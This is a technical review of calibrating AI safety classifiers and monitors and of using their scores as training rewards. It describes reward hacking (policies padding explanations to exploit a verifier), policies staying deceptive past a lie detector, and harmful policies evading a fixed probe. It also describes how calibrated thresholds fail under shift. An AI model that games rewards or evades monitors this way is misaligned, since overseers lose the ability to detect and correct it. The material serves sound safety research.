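The test used only 60 attacks, and the researchers chose the 0.03 threshold by trying values on those same attacks. The benign prompts came from the same dataset as the benign training data, so ordinary traffic could score higher. Some of the figures also conflict. Ahmed and colleagues put most DrAttack scores between 0.019 and 0.023, which a threshold of 0.03 would miss. They also report 95.2 per cent precision at a threshold of 0.25, which implies about 120 false positives, yet reportedly no benign prompt in that test set scored above 0.027.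 The study illustrates how a threshold can fail, but its exact numbers are unreliable.

One suggestion is to lower the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 when a prompt contains signs of DrAttack, such as the phrase "for educational purposes". This requires knowing the attack family in advance, so it wouldn't help with a new one.

### How conformal calibration works

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from the scores of safe cases and promises a false positive rate of at most *α*. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting adversarial inputs, gives the basic rule. Sort *n* safe scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position

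*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where ⌈·⌉ means rounding up. With 99 safe scores and *α* = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th score. If a new safe case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only five of those are above the threshold. The argument works for any distribution of scores and for any classifier, including a useless one. Random scores would also keep to the 5 per cent limit, while catching about 5 per cent of unsafe cases.

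A robot's score changes throughout an attempt, so *SAFE* uses a version that produces a threshold for each step:

*δ*ₜ = *μ*ₜ + *h*ₜ

Here *μ*ₜ is the average score of successful attempts at step *t*, and *h*ₜ is a margin above it. To set the margin, the method finds the largest deviation from the average in each calibration attempt, adjusted for how much scores usually vary at each step. It then makes the margin wide enough that a share 1 − *α* of those attempts would have triggered no alarm. The guarantee therefore covers whole attempts rather than single steps. A threshold that varies by step also suits the version of the detector that keeps a running total.

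The researchers calibrated on successful attempts at seen tasks, using only attempts they had kept out of training. They had already used the same attempts to choose the detector's settings, which slightly weakens the guarantee. *A Few Large Shifts* instead fixes the whole scoring method before scoring the calibration cases.

### Why a new task can break the promise

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely. A successful attempt at a new task may violate this assumption because it may involve unfamiliar objects or take longer, and either could raise its score even though nothing is going wrong. Other attempts at that task would probably score higher too, so the false alarms would be concentrated in that task.

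Even on familiar tasks, the threshold limits only the average false positive rate across tasks. A detector can meet a 5 per cent target with a false positive rate of 35 per cent on one of seven equally common tasks and zero on the others.

*SAFE* plots its true and false positive rates on unseen tasks for one random division of the tasks, without listing the values. The false positive rate stayed close to *α* for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 and for the SimplerEnv tasks, but exceeded it for π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO-10 and for the real robot. None of the baselines kept to *α* in all five settings either. *SAFE* reports that its detectors had higher true positive rates than the baselines, and that with π0-FAST and *α* = 0.15, one detector had flagged 40 per cent of failures after the first step. Very little can have gone wrong by then, so the detector may have recognised risky tasks or starting positions.

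*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026, preprint) reports a similar test. Its method looks for a threshold that, with high confidence, keeps the false positive rate within a set maximum and catches a minimum share of failures before they happen. On seen tasks, both targets were met in every run where the method found such a threshold, compared with 57 to 71 per cent of runs for the baselines. On unseen tasks, the false positive target was met in 40 to 86 per cent of these runs, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for the baselines. Even with this method, the false positive rate on unseen tasks exceeded its target in at least one run in seven.

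*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) argues that exchangeability holds approximately on unseen tasks because successful attempts scored similarly on seen and unseen tasks. That may be true of its own detector, but the results from *SAFE* and from Podolinsky and colleagues count against assuming it in general. Other developers can make the same comparison with their own detectors.

A threshold for monitoring software agents can also produce more false positives on test data than calibration suggested. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a threshold for a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes agents to planted instructions. The calibration data supported a false positive rate of at most 8.9 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. On the test data, the rate was 18.7 per cent, or 14 of 75 safe cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution,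 the probability of a rate this high would have been about 0.2 per cent.

### Tuning the threshold on other attacks

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested whether a threshold carries over to new attack families. They left out one family at a time, chose the threshold with the best F1 on benign prompts and the other families, then applied it to the family left out. The table gives ranges for the most sensitive version of their detector. The first row covers six language models, and the second covers averages over three collections of attacks.

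| Attacks used to choose the threshold | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All families | 0.81–0.86 | 0.87–0.92 |
| All except the one tested | 0.49–0.53 | 0.87–0.90 |

The AUROC hardly changed, while F1 fell by about a third of a point. Much of that fall may come from the mix of test cases, so it isn't enough to show that the threshold failed to transfer. The test with all families had 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts, whereas a single family has between 100 and 312 attacks. A threshold that catches 85 per cent of attacks and flags 17 per cent of benign prompts would have an F1 of 0.84 with 1,012 of each, but only 0.63 with 200 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts.

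The true and false positive rates for each attack family would show whether the threshold is at fault. If it is, the evaluator should see more missed attacks at a similar false positive rate, because a new attack family doesn't affect the scores of benign prompts. A classifier with trained weights, unlike this detector, could also rank prompts less accurately on a new family.

### How many safe cases a low rate requires

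If the true false positive rate is 0.1 per cent, an evaluator needs 10 / 0.001 = 10,000 safe cases to expect ten false positives. Even if ten occur, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate is wide, from about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. With 1,000 safe cases at the same true rate, the evaluator would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no false positives.

The table compares this with two lower requirements. The basic conformal rule needs at least 1/*α* − 1 safe cases, because with fewer it sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm. With the minimum number, the false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most *α* only on average over possible calibration sets. To be 95 per cent confident that the chosen threshold keeps the rate at or below *α*, the operator needs *n* safe cases, with *n* large enough that (1 − *α*)ⁿ is at most 0.05.

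| Target false positive rate | Conformal minimum | 95% confidence | Ten expected false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 100 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 200 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 10,000 |

In the first two columns of numbers, the threshold is the highest safe score in the calibration set, so one unusual case can make it far too high. Seligmann and colleagues calibrated their robot detectors on 20 successful attempts with a 5 per cent target. They warn that a single outlier lowered the true positive rate of some methods.

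All these numbers assume that cases are independent, but many attempts at the same few tasks are not. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* therefore counts templates instead of individual cases when many cases share a template. One of its datasets had 23 safe templates for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10 per cent target.

### Choosing a method for a new task

| Method | Data needed from the new task | Main assumption |
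|---|---|---|
| One global threshold | None | Safe cases score about as high as on familiar tasks |
| Threshold from a few labelled cases | Labelled safe cases, ideally some unsafe ones | The classifier still ranks well, and the labelled cases are typical |
| Normalised scores | Unlabelled cases | Most cases are safe, and only the centre and spread of the scores change |

A global threshold is the only one of these methods that works from the first case of a new task. To check whether it is likely to transfer, an evaluator can calculate the threshold each familiar task would need for the same false positive rate and see how much these thresholds vary. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a detector for attacks on language models, proposes reporting the spread of these thresholds across data sources. Each task's scores should come from a classifier trained without that task, or the spread will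 look too small.

A cautious operator could use the highest of these thresholds, but would then miss more unsafe cases on every other task. Even then, if the new task is exchangeable with the seven familiar ones, there is a one in eight chance that it needs a higher threshold than any of them. The default threshold of 0.5 is rarely a good substitute. When Fomin pooled the results from his held-out datasets, the best threshold was 0.01, with an F1 of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at the default. He found that threshold using the held-out labels, which an operator wouldn't have.

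A few labelled cases can greatly improve the threshold when the classifier already ranks cases well. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) applied guard models to violations of written rules such as data protection law. Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.908 but an F1 of only 0.158 at its own threshold. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs raised the F1 to 0.804. But ten pairs are too few to guarantee a low false positive rate. Even with 20 safe cases and a 5 per cent target, the true false positive rate would exceed 14 per cent for about one calibration set in 20.

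Resetting the threshold with labelled cases from a new task can't fix a classifier that no longer reliably scores unsafe cases above safe ones. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports that probes with thresholds set for a 5 per cent false positive rate had rates of 55.0 to 79.5 per cent on a different benchmark. Resetting the threshold on benign cases from that benchmark brought the rate back to about 5 per cent, but the probes then caught only 6 to 14 per cent of unsafe cases on average. Choosing the threshold with the test labels barely helped. An evaluator should therefore check the AUROC on the new task before adjusting the threshold. Once a task's labelled cases are used to set the threshold, the task no longer counts as unseen, so its result should be reported separately.

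Normalising needs no labels. The operator subtracts the median score for the task and divides by a measure of spread:

*z* = (*s* − median) / MAD

where MAD is the median distance of the scores from their median. This would correct the shifts in the first table if unsafe cases were rare. It fails when they are common. On the cube-stacking task from *SAFE*, where the robot failed 57 per cent of the time, a typical attempt is a failure, so normalising would make failure look normal. Flagging the top 5 per cent of scores has the same weakness. It could catch at most 9 per cent of the failures on that task, and on a task with no failures it would still flag one attempt in 20.

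The operator also has to collect some cases before computing the first normalised score. Alshaalan and Rodrigues avoid this wait by taking the median and spread from the chatbot's fixed system prompt, which is available before any user writes. They assume that the next word is about as predictable in harmless user messages as in the system prompt.

Monitoring unlabelled scores can at least reveal that something has changed. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a monitor of the score distribution detected a shift in 694 of 800 tests, with false alarm rates of 2 to 10 per cent. But scores could rise because safe cases now score higher, which calls for a higher threshold, or because more cases are unsafe, in which case a higher threshold would miss more of them. Someone therefore has to label a sample before changing the threshold.

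## Deciding whether the score is fit to tune a policy

Unlike a wrong flag, which affects one case, a wrong score in training can change how the policy behaves in every later case, and nobody reviews the scores one by one. A developer therefore has good reason to test a classifier before tuning a policy with it. Studies differ on how well such a test predicts the result of tuning, partly because of how the score is used in training.

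### Rewards, filters and switches

The simplest safety signal is a reward or a penalty. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method for language models, samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The advantage of output *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Adding the same amount to the reward of every sampled answer to a prompt doesn't change their advantages, so a classifier that detects risky prompts but not risky answers contributes nothing to training. If all the sampled answers to a prompt get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

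The developer can also use the score to prepare training data. They might drop examples that the classifier rates as unsafe, or sample two answers to each prompt and use the scores to decide which one the policy should prefer.

On their harder task, Srinivasan and colleagues used the critic both as a penalty and to filter actions. They had trained it on attempts in which it was already blocking actions. Data from an early, reckless policy would have made even cautious actions look dangerous, because that policy often followed them with reckless ones.

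Tayal and Nambi use their critic as a switch on the gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy. At each observation, the update reduces

*L* = *ζ* · *L*(task) + (1 − *ζ*) · *β* · *L*(safety)

where *L*(task) is the usual loss for the task reward, *L*(safety) is the negative of the critic's safety value, and *ζ* is 1 if the critic rates the policy's action as safe and 0 otherwise. The weight *β* increases when the robot exceeds a budget for unsafe behaviour.

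If the critic wrongly rates an action as safe, safety has no influence on that update, and if it wrongly rates one as unsafe, the task reward has no influence. When *ζ* is 0, the policy moves towards whichever nearby actions the critic values more. The critic therefore has to compare actions in the same state, and a high pooled AUROC is no evidence that it can.

Neither method tests whether the critic separates safe from unsafe behaviour on new tasks before using it to tune the policy. The fine-tuning algorithm from Srinivasan and colleagues starts using the critic at the first step of the harder task. They report fewer safety incidents than with other methods, but that result reflects the whole system, not the critic alone. Tayal and Nambi train the critic alongside the policy, so there is no finished critic to test beforehand. They do check the labels for ranking errors. An offline procedure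 finds safe camera frames that the vision-language model ranked as more dangerous than unsafe ones, then asks a larger model for a new question that would separate them. The procedure does not compare alternative actions in the same frame.

### From ranking errors to wrong labels

Suppose a developer samples two outputs for the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and labels the one with the lower risk score as preferred. The label is wrong whenever the unsafe output scores lower. If the developer breaks ties at random, the expected share of wrong labels is 1 minus the within-decision AUROC.

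| Within-decision AUROC | Correct labels per 1,000 pairs | Wrong labels | Surplus of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 560 | 440 | 120 |
| 0.75 | 750 | 250 | 500 |
| 0.90 | 900 | 100 | 800 |

None of Bolla's critics achieved an AUROC above 0.56 within a decision. A developer who knew only the highest pooled figure, 0.864, might have expected about 14 per cent of the labels to be wrong instead of 44 per cent. This is the main reason to check first, because the labels would look the same in either case and the developer would discover the mistake only after tuning.

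The calculation covers only pairs with one safe and one unsafe output. If 10 per cent of a policy's outputs are unsafe, independently of one another, these make up 18 per cent of pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). In the other 82 per cent, both outputs have the same safety label, so the classifier's preference must reflect something else, such as length or tone. The policy learns from those pairs too, which may be why the small Qwen model came to refuse almost everything, since a guard model can score a refusal above a harmless answer without lowering its AUROC. Leaving out pairs with similar scores would remove some of these accidental preferences.

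Random labelling errors do the least damage because many of them cancel out. If the classifier consistently labels one kind of unsafe output as safe, the policy can learn to produce that kind more often.

### Selection error and the training that followed

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured ranking errors before training and then recorded how the training went. Their preprint concerns rule sets that allow or block an agent's actions according to ten features, such as the tool it is trying to use and its level of authorisation. A 4-billion-parameter language model had to explain each decision by citing the features behind it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered and compute a true reward for every explanation. The study concerns faithful explanations rather than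 unsafe behaviour, but few safety datasets offer an exact measure to compare against.

The researchers trained the model with several flawed verifiers. A verifier is the program or model that supplies the reward. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations whose true rewards differ, counting ties as one half. Selection error equals one minus the pairwise ranking accuracy. If the true reward is either safe or unsafe and both outputs answer the same prompt, it also equals one minus the within-decision AUROC. The researchers didn't need a policy to measure it because they constructed the explanations themselves. Some were accurate, some included irrelevant features and some were wrong.

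The table shows the true reward after 150 training steps, measured on four rule sets held out of training. The reward started at 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | What it rewards | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Citing the right features and no others | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Stating the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
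| Sufficiency | Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Citing the right features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noisy, 15% | As exact, but misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 5% | As exact, but misreads 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Coarse | As exact, but can't tell three similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

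With the sufficiency verifier, the policy learned to pad its explanations. One late example cites eight features when three were enough. In the first run, the verifier's average reward on the held-out rule sets reached an almost perfect 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A developer who watched only the verifier's reward would have missed this decline.

The outcome-only verifier had by far the highest selection error but did less damage than the sufficiency verifier. The policy nearly always stated the right decision, so the outcome-only verifier soon gave every explanation the maximum score. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the rewards were the same, so the policy had nothing to learn from.

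Selection error is therefore not enough to predict the damage, which Arunkumar and colleagues define as the true reward lost compared with training on the exact verifier. They fitted the formula

damage ≈ *β* · *s* · *u*

where *s* is the selection error and *u* is the share of training steps in which the rewards varied. The factor *β* was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which overrate explanations on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. Their explanation is that an optimistic verifier rewards some bad behaviour that the policy can learn, whereas a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good behaviour.

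Verifiers that misjudged the size of the reward but mostly ranked explanations correctly did little harm. One used an outdated rule set with a rule missing, and by the end of training it underrated explanations by more than 0.3, but the policy still reached 0.875 and 0.840. A language model acting as judge initially gave explanations an average of 0.884, against a true average of 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. However, its selection error was only 0.09, and in a single run the policy finished at 0.865, level with the exact verifier. The coarse verifier was less consistent, since one of its two runs lost slightly more than the margin the researchers had set for "harmless".

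Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and two base models. Training with the sufficiency verifier reduced true reward in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven. The losses were between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. Changing the size of the trained component, the numerical precision and the length of training did not explain the difference. Optimistic errors still did more damage than pessimistic ones, but the fitted values of *β* were less than a third of the originals. On a second set of tasks, based on 14 public access policies, the base model already did so well that there was little left to learn, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero. The evidence supports using selection error and its direction to warn that a policy may lose true reward, but not to predict how much it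 will lose.

### A check that stopped a reward

In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) used language models to score moves in two card games with hidden information, Leduc and Goofspiel. Before releasing a reward, they required it to order at least 75 per cent of test pairs correctly, with no more than 5 per cent of requests failing and no leakage of test positions.

| Reward | Pairs ordered correctly | Accuracy | Decision |
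|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, version 0.1 | 9 of 24 | 37.5% | Stopped |
| Goofspiel, version 0.1 | 7 of 29 | 24.1% | Stopped |
| Goofspiel, version 0.2 | 18 of 29 | 62.1% | Stopped |

All three met the other two conditions but failed on accuracy, so the researchers did not release a stored table of scores for either Goofspiel reward or the Leduc reward. Their earlier Connect Four experiments had used such a table to supply rewards during training.

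A later version of the Leduc reward ordered 20 of 24 pairs correctly. Under the leakage condition, Luan and colleagues counted this result as a revalidation rather than independent confirmation, because all 24 positions had appeared in the development set for the previous version.

Tests this small often give the wrong result when a reward's true accuracy is near the pass mark. With 29 independent pairs, a reward needs 22 correct to reach 75 per cent. A reward with a true accuracy of 65 per cent would pass about 15 per cent of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 80 per cent would fail about 21 per cent of the time.

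### Auditing each training example

Another kind of check tests individual scores instead of the whole classifier. Kong, Xu and colleagues used one to choose training examples for a robot policy in *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026). For each starting position, they had an existing action sequence and four alternatives, each at most eight commands long. A video model generated footage of what each sequence would do, and a reward model scored the footage for progress, safety and other qualities. They then trained the policy to imitate one real recording per starting position.

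The reward model ordered only 57.8 per cent of candidate pairs correctly. When the researchers took its top choice in each of 384 test positions, that choice replaced the existing sequence 310 times, and 219 of the replacements were actually worse. They therefore trained a second model, the auditor, to recognise cases where the reward model gives a high score to a poor sequence. A replacement then had to beat the existing sequence by a set margin and also pass the audit. This cut the number of replacements to 111, of which 59 were worse.

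| Training examples | Success rate after tuning |
|---|---|
| Existing sequences | 73.25% |
| Highest-scoring sequences | 74.23% |
| Highest-scoring, with a margin | 74.78% |
| Highest-scoring, with a margin and the audit | 76.25% |

The audit raised the success rate in simulation by 1.47 percentage points and helped with all three random seeds. The 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.1 to 2.8 points, treating the seeds as independent. Success rates in simulation don't measure whether the tuned policy was safer. On a real robot, Kong and colleagues tested only the choice of recordings. The number of clean completions, with no collision or similar fault, rose from 35 to 42 out of 60.

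The study held out source trajectories but not tasks, so the gain was measured only on tasks used to train the reward model and the auditor. The auditor's AUROC of 0.77 pools sequences from different starting positions, so it may partly reflect an ability to recognise positions where the reward model tends to overestimate. The reward model seriously overestimated only 23 of the 310 sequences, which gives the AUROC a standard error of about 0.06.

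### Why a good ranking may not produce a good policy

The main evidence against relying on such checks comes from reward models, which score the quality of a language model's answers during tuning. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. They compared each copy's pairwise accuracy with how much true reward a policy gained when tuned on that copy.

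The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-*n* sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It was 0.61 for PPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the policy itself. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak and positive. Squaring the ordinary correlations suggests that accuracy accounts for about 57 per cent of the variation in performance with best-of-*n* and 41 per cent with PPO. Accuracy is useful for rejecting poor reward models, but models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

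One reason is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is taken over the outputs that the initial policy gives to each prompt. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. A reward can rank every pair correctly and still have almost no variance, if it gives nearly identical scores to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce. The outcome-only verifier's 137 steps without a signal are an extreme case of low variance.

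Razin and colleagues tested this by compressing the scores of a perfectly accurate reward while keeping their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that a change of units could not explain the result. In the first epochs of training, a language model improved more slowly with the compressed reward than with learned reward models that ordered only 59 to 66 per cent of the policy's own outputs correctly. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 with a combined measure of variance and accuracy. The correlation with accuracy is negative partly because the comparison included a reward designed to be accurate but to produce slow improvement.

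Slow learning is a smaller problem for safety than learning the wrong thing. Razin and colleagues note that accurate rewards are usually harder to exploit in long training runs, and they prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice for best-of-*n*. They argue for measuring variance as well as accuracy. Variance also depends on the policy, so if a policy already gives safe answers to almost every prompt, a safety classifier's scores may vary little, even if the classifier worked well with an earlier policy.

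The two studies disagree about which outputs to test on. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using outputs of the model they were about to tune. The rank correlation with the PPO results rose from 0.61 to 0.65, but the one for best-of-*n* fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' outputs but low accuracy on the policy's own were poor at training the policy and tended to lead to reward hacking, where the reward rises while performance on the true objective falls. The studies probably disagree because they produced their reward models differently. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped labels, which should reduce accuracy on all outputs to a similar extent, so the choice of test outputs matters little. Razin and colleagues trained their reward models on different mixtures of outputs, and one of them had an accuracy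 of 0.76 on other models' outputs and 0.59 on the policy's. A safety classifier trained on public datasets is closer to the second situation, which favours testing on the policy's own outputs.

A ranking test can also miss how the choice of threshold affects tuning. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a lie detector to help label the data for tuning language models. Some of the tuned policies became honest, while others remained deceptive in ways that the detector missed. Honesty was more likely when the detector had a high true positive rate and when the policy learned from existing answers instead of exploring new ones. Policies that did explore were more likely to be honest when training kept them close to an honest reference model. Cundy and Gleave varied the true positive rate by moving the detector's threshold, which doesn't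 affect its AUROC, so a detector with the same AUROC could lead to either outcome. They tested only one dataset. They recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to look for evasion.

A reward that passes a ranking test may still fail to improve a policy. In the Connect Four experiments by Luan and colleagues, the language model that supplied the stored scores had ordered about 88 per cent of 80 test pairs correctly. When the researchers later replayed the trained conventional policies under common conditions, those trained with the scores won 133 of 200 games, the same number as those trained without them. In the first batch of experiments, the lookup had found a stored score for only about a third of the moves, so much of the signal never reached the policy, a problem that a test of the classifier alone would not reveal.

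### Tolerable noise and direct tests

Some ranking errors do little harm. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that random errors of up to 15 per cent were benign when the reward depended only on the outcome. In their own experiment, a verifier that misread 5 per cent of features made at least one mistake on about 40 per cent of explanations (1 − 0.95¹⁰), yet the policy trained with it reached 0.821, close to the result with the exact verifier. At 15 per cent, about 80 per cent of explanations were affected and the policy ended worse than it began. The optimiser also matters. In an earlier version that did not limit the size of each update, the same 15 per cent noise reduced the true reward to 0.083.

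A developer could skip the check, tune a copy of the policy and test the copy. This may well take less work for a small model. Arunkumar and colleagues completed their 15 original runs in about 30 hours on one laptop, or two hours per run. Labelling alternative actions for a robot can take more work than that, because someone has to build a simulator that can replay each decision.

Wen and colleagues argue the opposite for larger models. Tuning is expensive, and a bad result doesn't show whether the reward or the training method was at fault. A direct test also needs a safety measure independent of the classifier, because a policy tuned on a score will usually do well on that score. If unsafe behaviour is rare, measuring a change in its frequency may take thousands of attempts, and on a physical robot those attempts could cause the damage the classifier is supposed to prevent.

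### Necessary, sufficient or neither

A pass mark of 75 per cent pairwise accuracy would have accepted the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers, which had accuracies of about 79 and 87 per cent (counting ties as one half) but made the policy worse. It would have rejected the reward model used by Kong and colleagues, which had an accuracy of 57.8 per cent but improved the policy even before they added the audit. The test pairs differed in difficulty between these studies, so the comparison is rough, but it is evidence against treating any fixed accuracy as necessary or sufficient.

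The difference in outcome probably depends on how strongly the training optimised the score. Kong and colleagues used their scores once, to choose among five recorded sequences, whereas the policies that learned to pad had 150 steps in which to find and exploit a weakness. Accuracy also predicted results better for best-of-*n* than for PPO, and policies that could explore were more likely to evade the lie detector. A check before tuning is therefore most informative when the score will only filter existing examples, and least informative when the policy is rewarded for each new output it generates, because separability may then decline during tuning.

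Failing the check is more conclusive than passing it. If a classifier's within-decision AUROC is close to 0.5 on new tasks, its ranking of the options within a decision is almost unrelated to their safety, and there is little reason to expect tuning on it to make the policy safer. A reward that favours the wrong actions can be much worse than no reward. Luan and colleagues trained Connect Four policies with a rule-based reward for good moves in addition to the reward for winning. The policies won 46.7 per cent of their games with both rewards and 57.2 per cent with the reward for winning alone. When the researchers reversed the sign of the rule-based reward, the win rate fell to 2.8 per cent.

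The evidence supports using the check as a screen. It can reject a classifier before anyone pays for a tuning run, but a classifier that passes still needs a short trial run with an independent measure of safety. A defensible check would include the following:

- **Unseen tasks.** The tasks should be new to the classifier, but the prompts should still resemble those that the developer will use for tuning, since Wen and colleagues found that rewording more of the test prompts weakened the correlation between accuracy and the PPO results.
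- **Ranking within a decision.** The evaluator needs several outputs for each prompt or state, including at least one safe and one unsafe. With five answers per prompt instead of two, the rank correlation between accuracy and the PPO results rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.
- **Outputs from the policy to be tuned.** The evaluator should add some bad outputs that the policy doesn't yet produce but could easily learn, such as padded answers or blanket refusals. A policy that never pads gives no warning that the classifier rewards padding.
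- **Variance of the scores.** The evaluator should report how much scores vary among outputs for the same prompt, and for what share of prompts they hardly vary at all.
- **Direction of error.** Unsafe outputs with safe scores deserve more attention than safe outputs with unsafe scores, especially if they have something in common that the policy could learn to imitate.
- **A pass mark fixed beforehand.** The mark should reflect how the developer will use the score and apply to the lower end of the confidence interval. An average within-decision AUROC of 0.80 with an interval of ±0.11, for example, would fail a mark of 0.75.

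## Measuring again as the policy changes

A check before tuning tests the classifier only on outputs from the untuned policy. After tuning, the policy may write longer answers, approach tasks differently or refuse more often, and nobody has tested the classifier on those outputs. Tuning also favours whatever the classifier scores as safe, including unsafe outputs it misjudges. A probe has a further weakness if it reads the model being tuned, because the same sentence can produce different activations after an update.

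### What selection alone does to AUROC

AUROC can fall even if neither the classifier nor any single output changes. Suppose safe and unsafe scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and the AUROC is 0.95. A developer sets a threshold that 1 per cent of safe outputs exceed and removes every output above it. This also removes half of the unsafe outputs, as in the earlier calculation for this AUROC. The table shows what happens to the pairs of safe and unsafe outputs, starting with 1,000 of each.

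| Pairs of one unsafe and one safe output | Number | In the right order |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,000,000 | 950,000 |
| Lost with the 500 flagged unsafe outputs | 500,000 | 498,800 |
| Lost with the 10 flagged safe outputs | 5,000 | 0 |
| Remaining | 495,000 | 451,200 |

The AUROC on the remaining outputs is 0.91. A threshold that 10 per cent of safe outputs exceed removes about 85 per cent of the unsafe outputs, and the AUROC on the remaining outputs is then about 0.85. In both cases the old threshold catches none of the remaining unsafe outputs.

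Later checks can be compared with this calculation. Successful filtering that halves the number of unsafe outputs would lower the figure from 0.95 to roughly 0.91. A much larger fall, or a fall with no reduction in unsafe outputs, suggests that the policy has moved towards outputs that the classifier misjudges. A reward can cause this shift because it makes the unsafe outputs that survive filtering more likely, along with the safe ones.

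### Reward models on a moving policy

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) measured the decline for reward models, which score quality rather than safety. The researchers used four synthetic tasks with a known true reward, such as fitting as many words as possible from a list of 30 into a 50-word answer. A reward model trained on 50,000 preferences over early outputs labelled pairs of new outputs throughout tuning. At intervals, the researchers checked how often it ordered the current policy's pairs correctly. Its accuracy fell on most of the tasks and was at some points about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

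They compared this with a reward model that they updated during the run with 1,000 to 4,000 new correct labels, depending on the task. Its accuracy stayed above chance and sometimes rose, although it was trained on far fewer labels in total. The policies were small, with 125 million parameters on three tasks and 1.3 billion on the fourth. In a more realistic chat setting, the updated model also did better than the fixed one, but by less.

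A 2025 paper gives a reason for the decline. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model of limited capacity can't fit the true reward everywhere, so training makes it accurate on the outputs it was given, at the expense of others. The best fit for the first policy's outputs is then usually not the best fit for a later policy's, even with unlimited labels. The proposed remedy is to retrain on the old labels but give each pair of outputs *y*₁ and *y*₂ to prompt *x* the weight

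*w* = *π*ₙ(*y*₁|*x*) · *π*ₙ(*y*₂|*x*) / [*π*₀(*y*₁|*x*) · *π*₀(*y*₂|*x*)]

where *π*₀ and *π*ₙ are the probabilities under the first and the current policy. Pairs that the current policy is likely to produce count for more.

On a summarisation task, ordinary PPO produced summaries that beat a reference 59.6 per cent of the time, and the full method 71.7 per cent, in one run of each. Most of that gain came from a separate change, anchoring the policy to its latest version instead of its first, which alone raised the rate to 67.5 per cent. Reweighting also can't help much with behaviour that the first policy almost never showed, because the old data contain hardly any examples of it.

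The decline isn't inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a reward for correct answers over 100 steps of training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and checked all 25,600 sampled answers against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, so the policy had not found a way to earn undeserved reward. However, the run was short, the questions had clear answers, and the comparison measured the size of the reward, not how it ranked answers to the same prompt.

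### Probes that read the model being tuned

One preprint tests safety classifiers directly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes for harmfulness as the training signal for two language models that comply with harmful requests. With a single probe, the loss for each token was

max(0, 1 + *z*)

where *z* is the probe's score and a positive score means harmful. The loss is zero once every token scores −1 or lower.

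When the researchers left the probe fixed, the loss went to zero but the answers stayed harmful. The answers still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, an automatic measure of harmful compliance, for every model and type of probe. The probe was therefore flagging almost nothing in the answers used for tuning at its own threshold. Tuning had moved the policy's activations across the probe's boundary without removing the harmful behaviour, much as some policies in the lie-detector study learned to evade detection.

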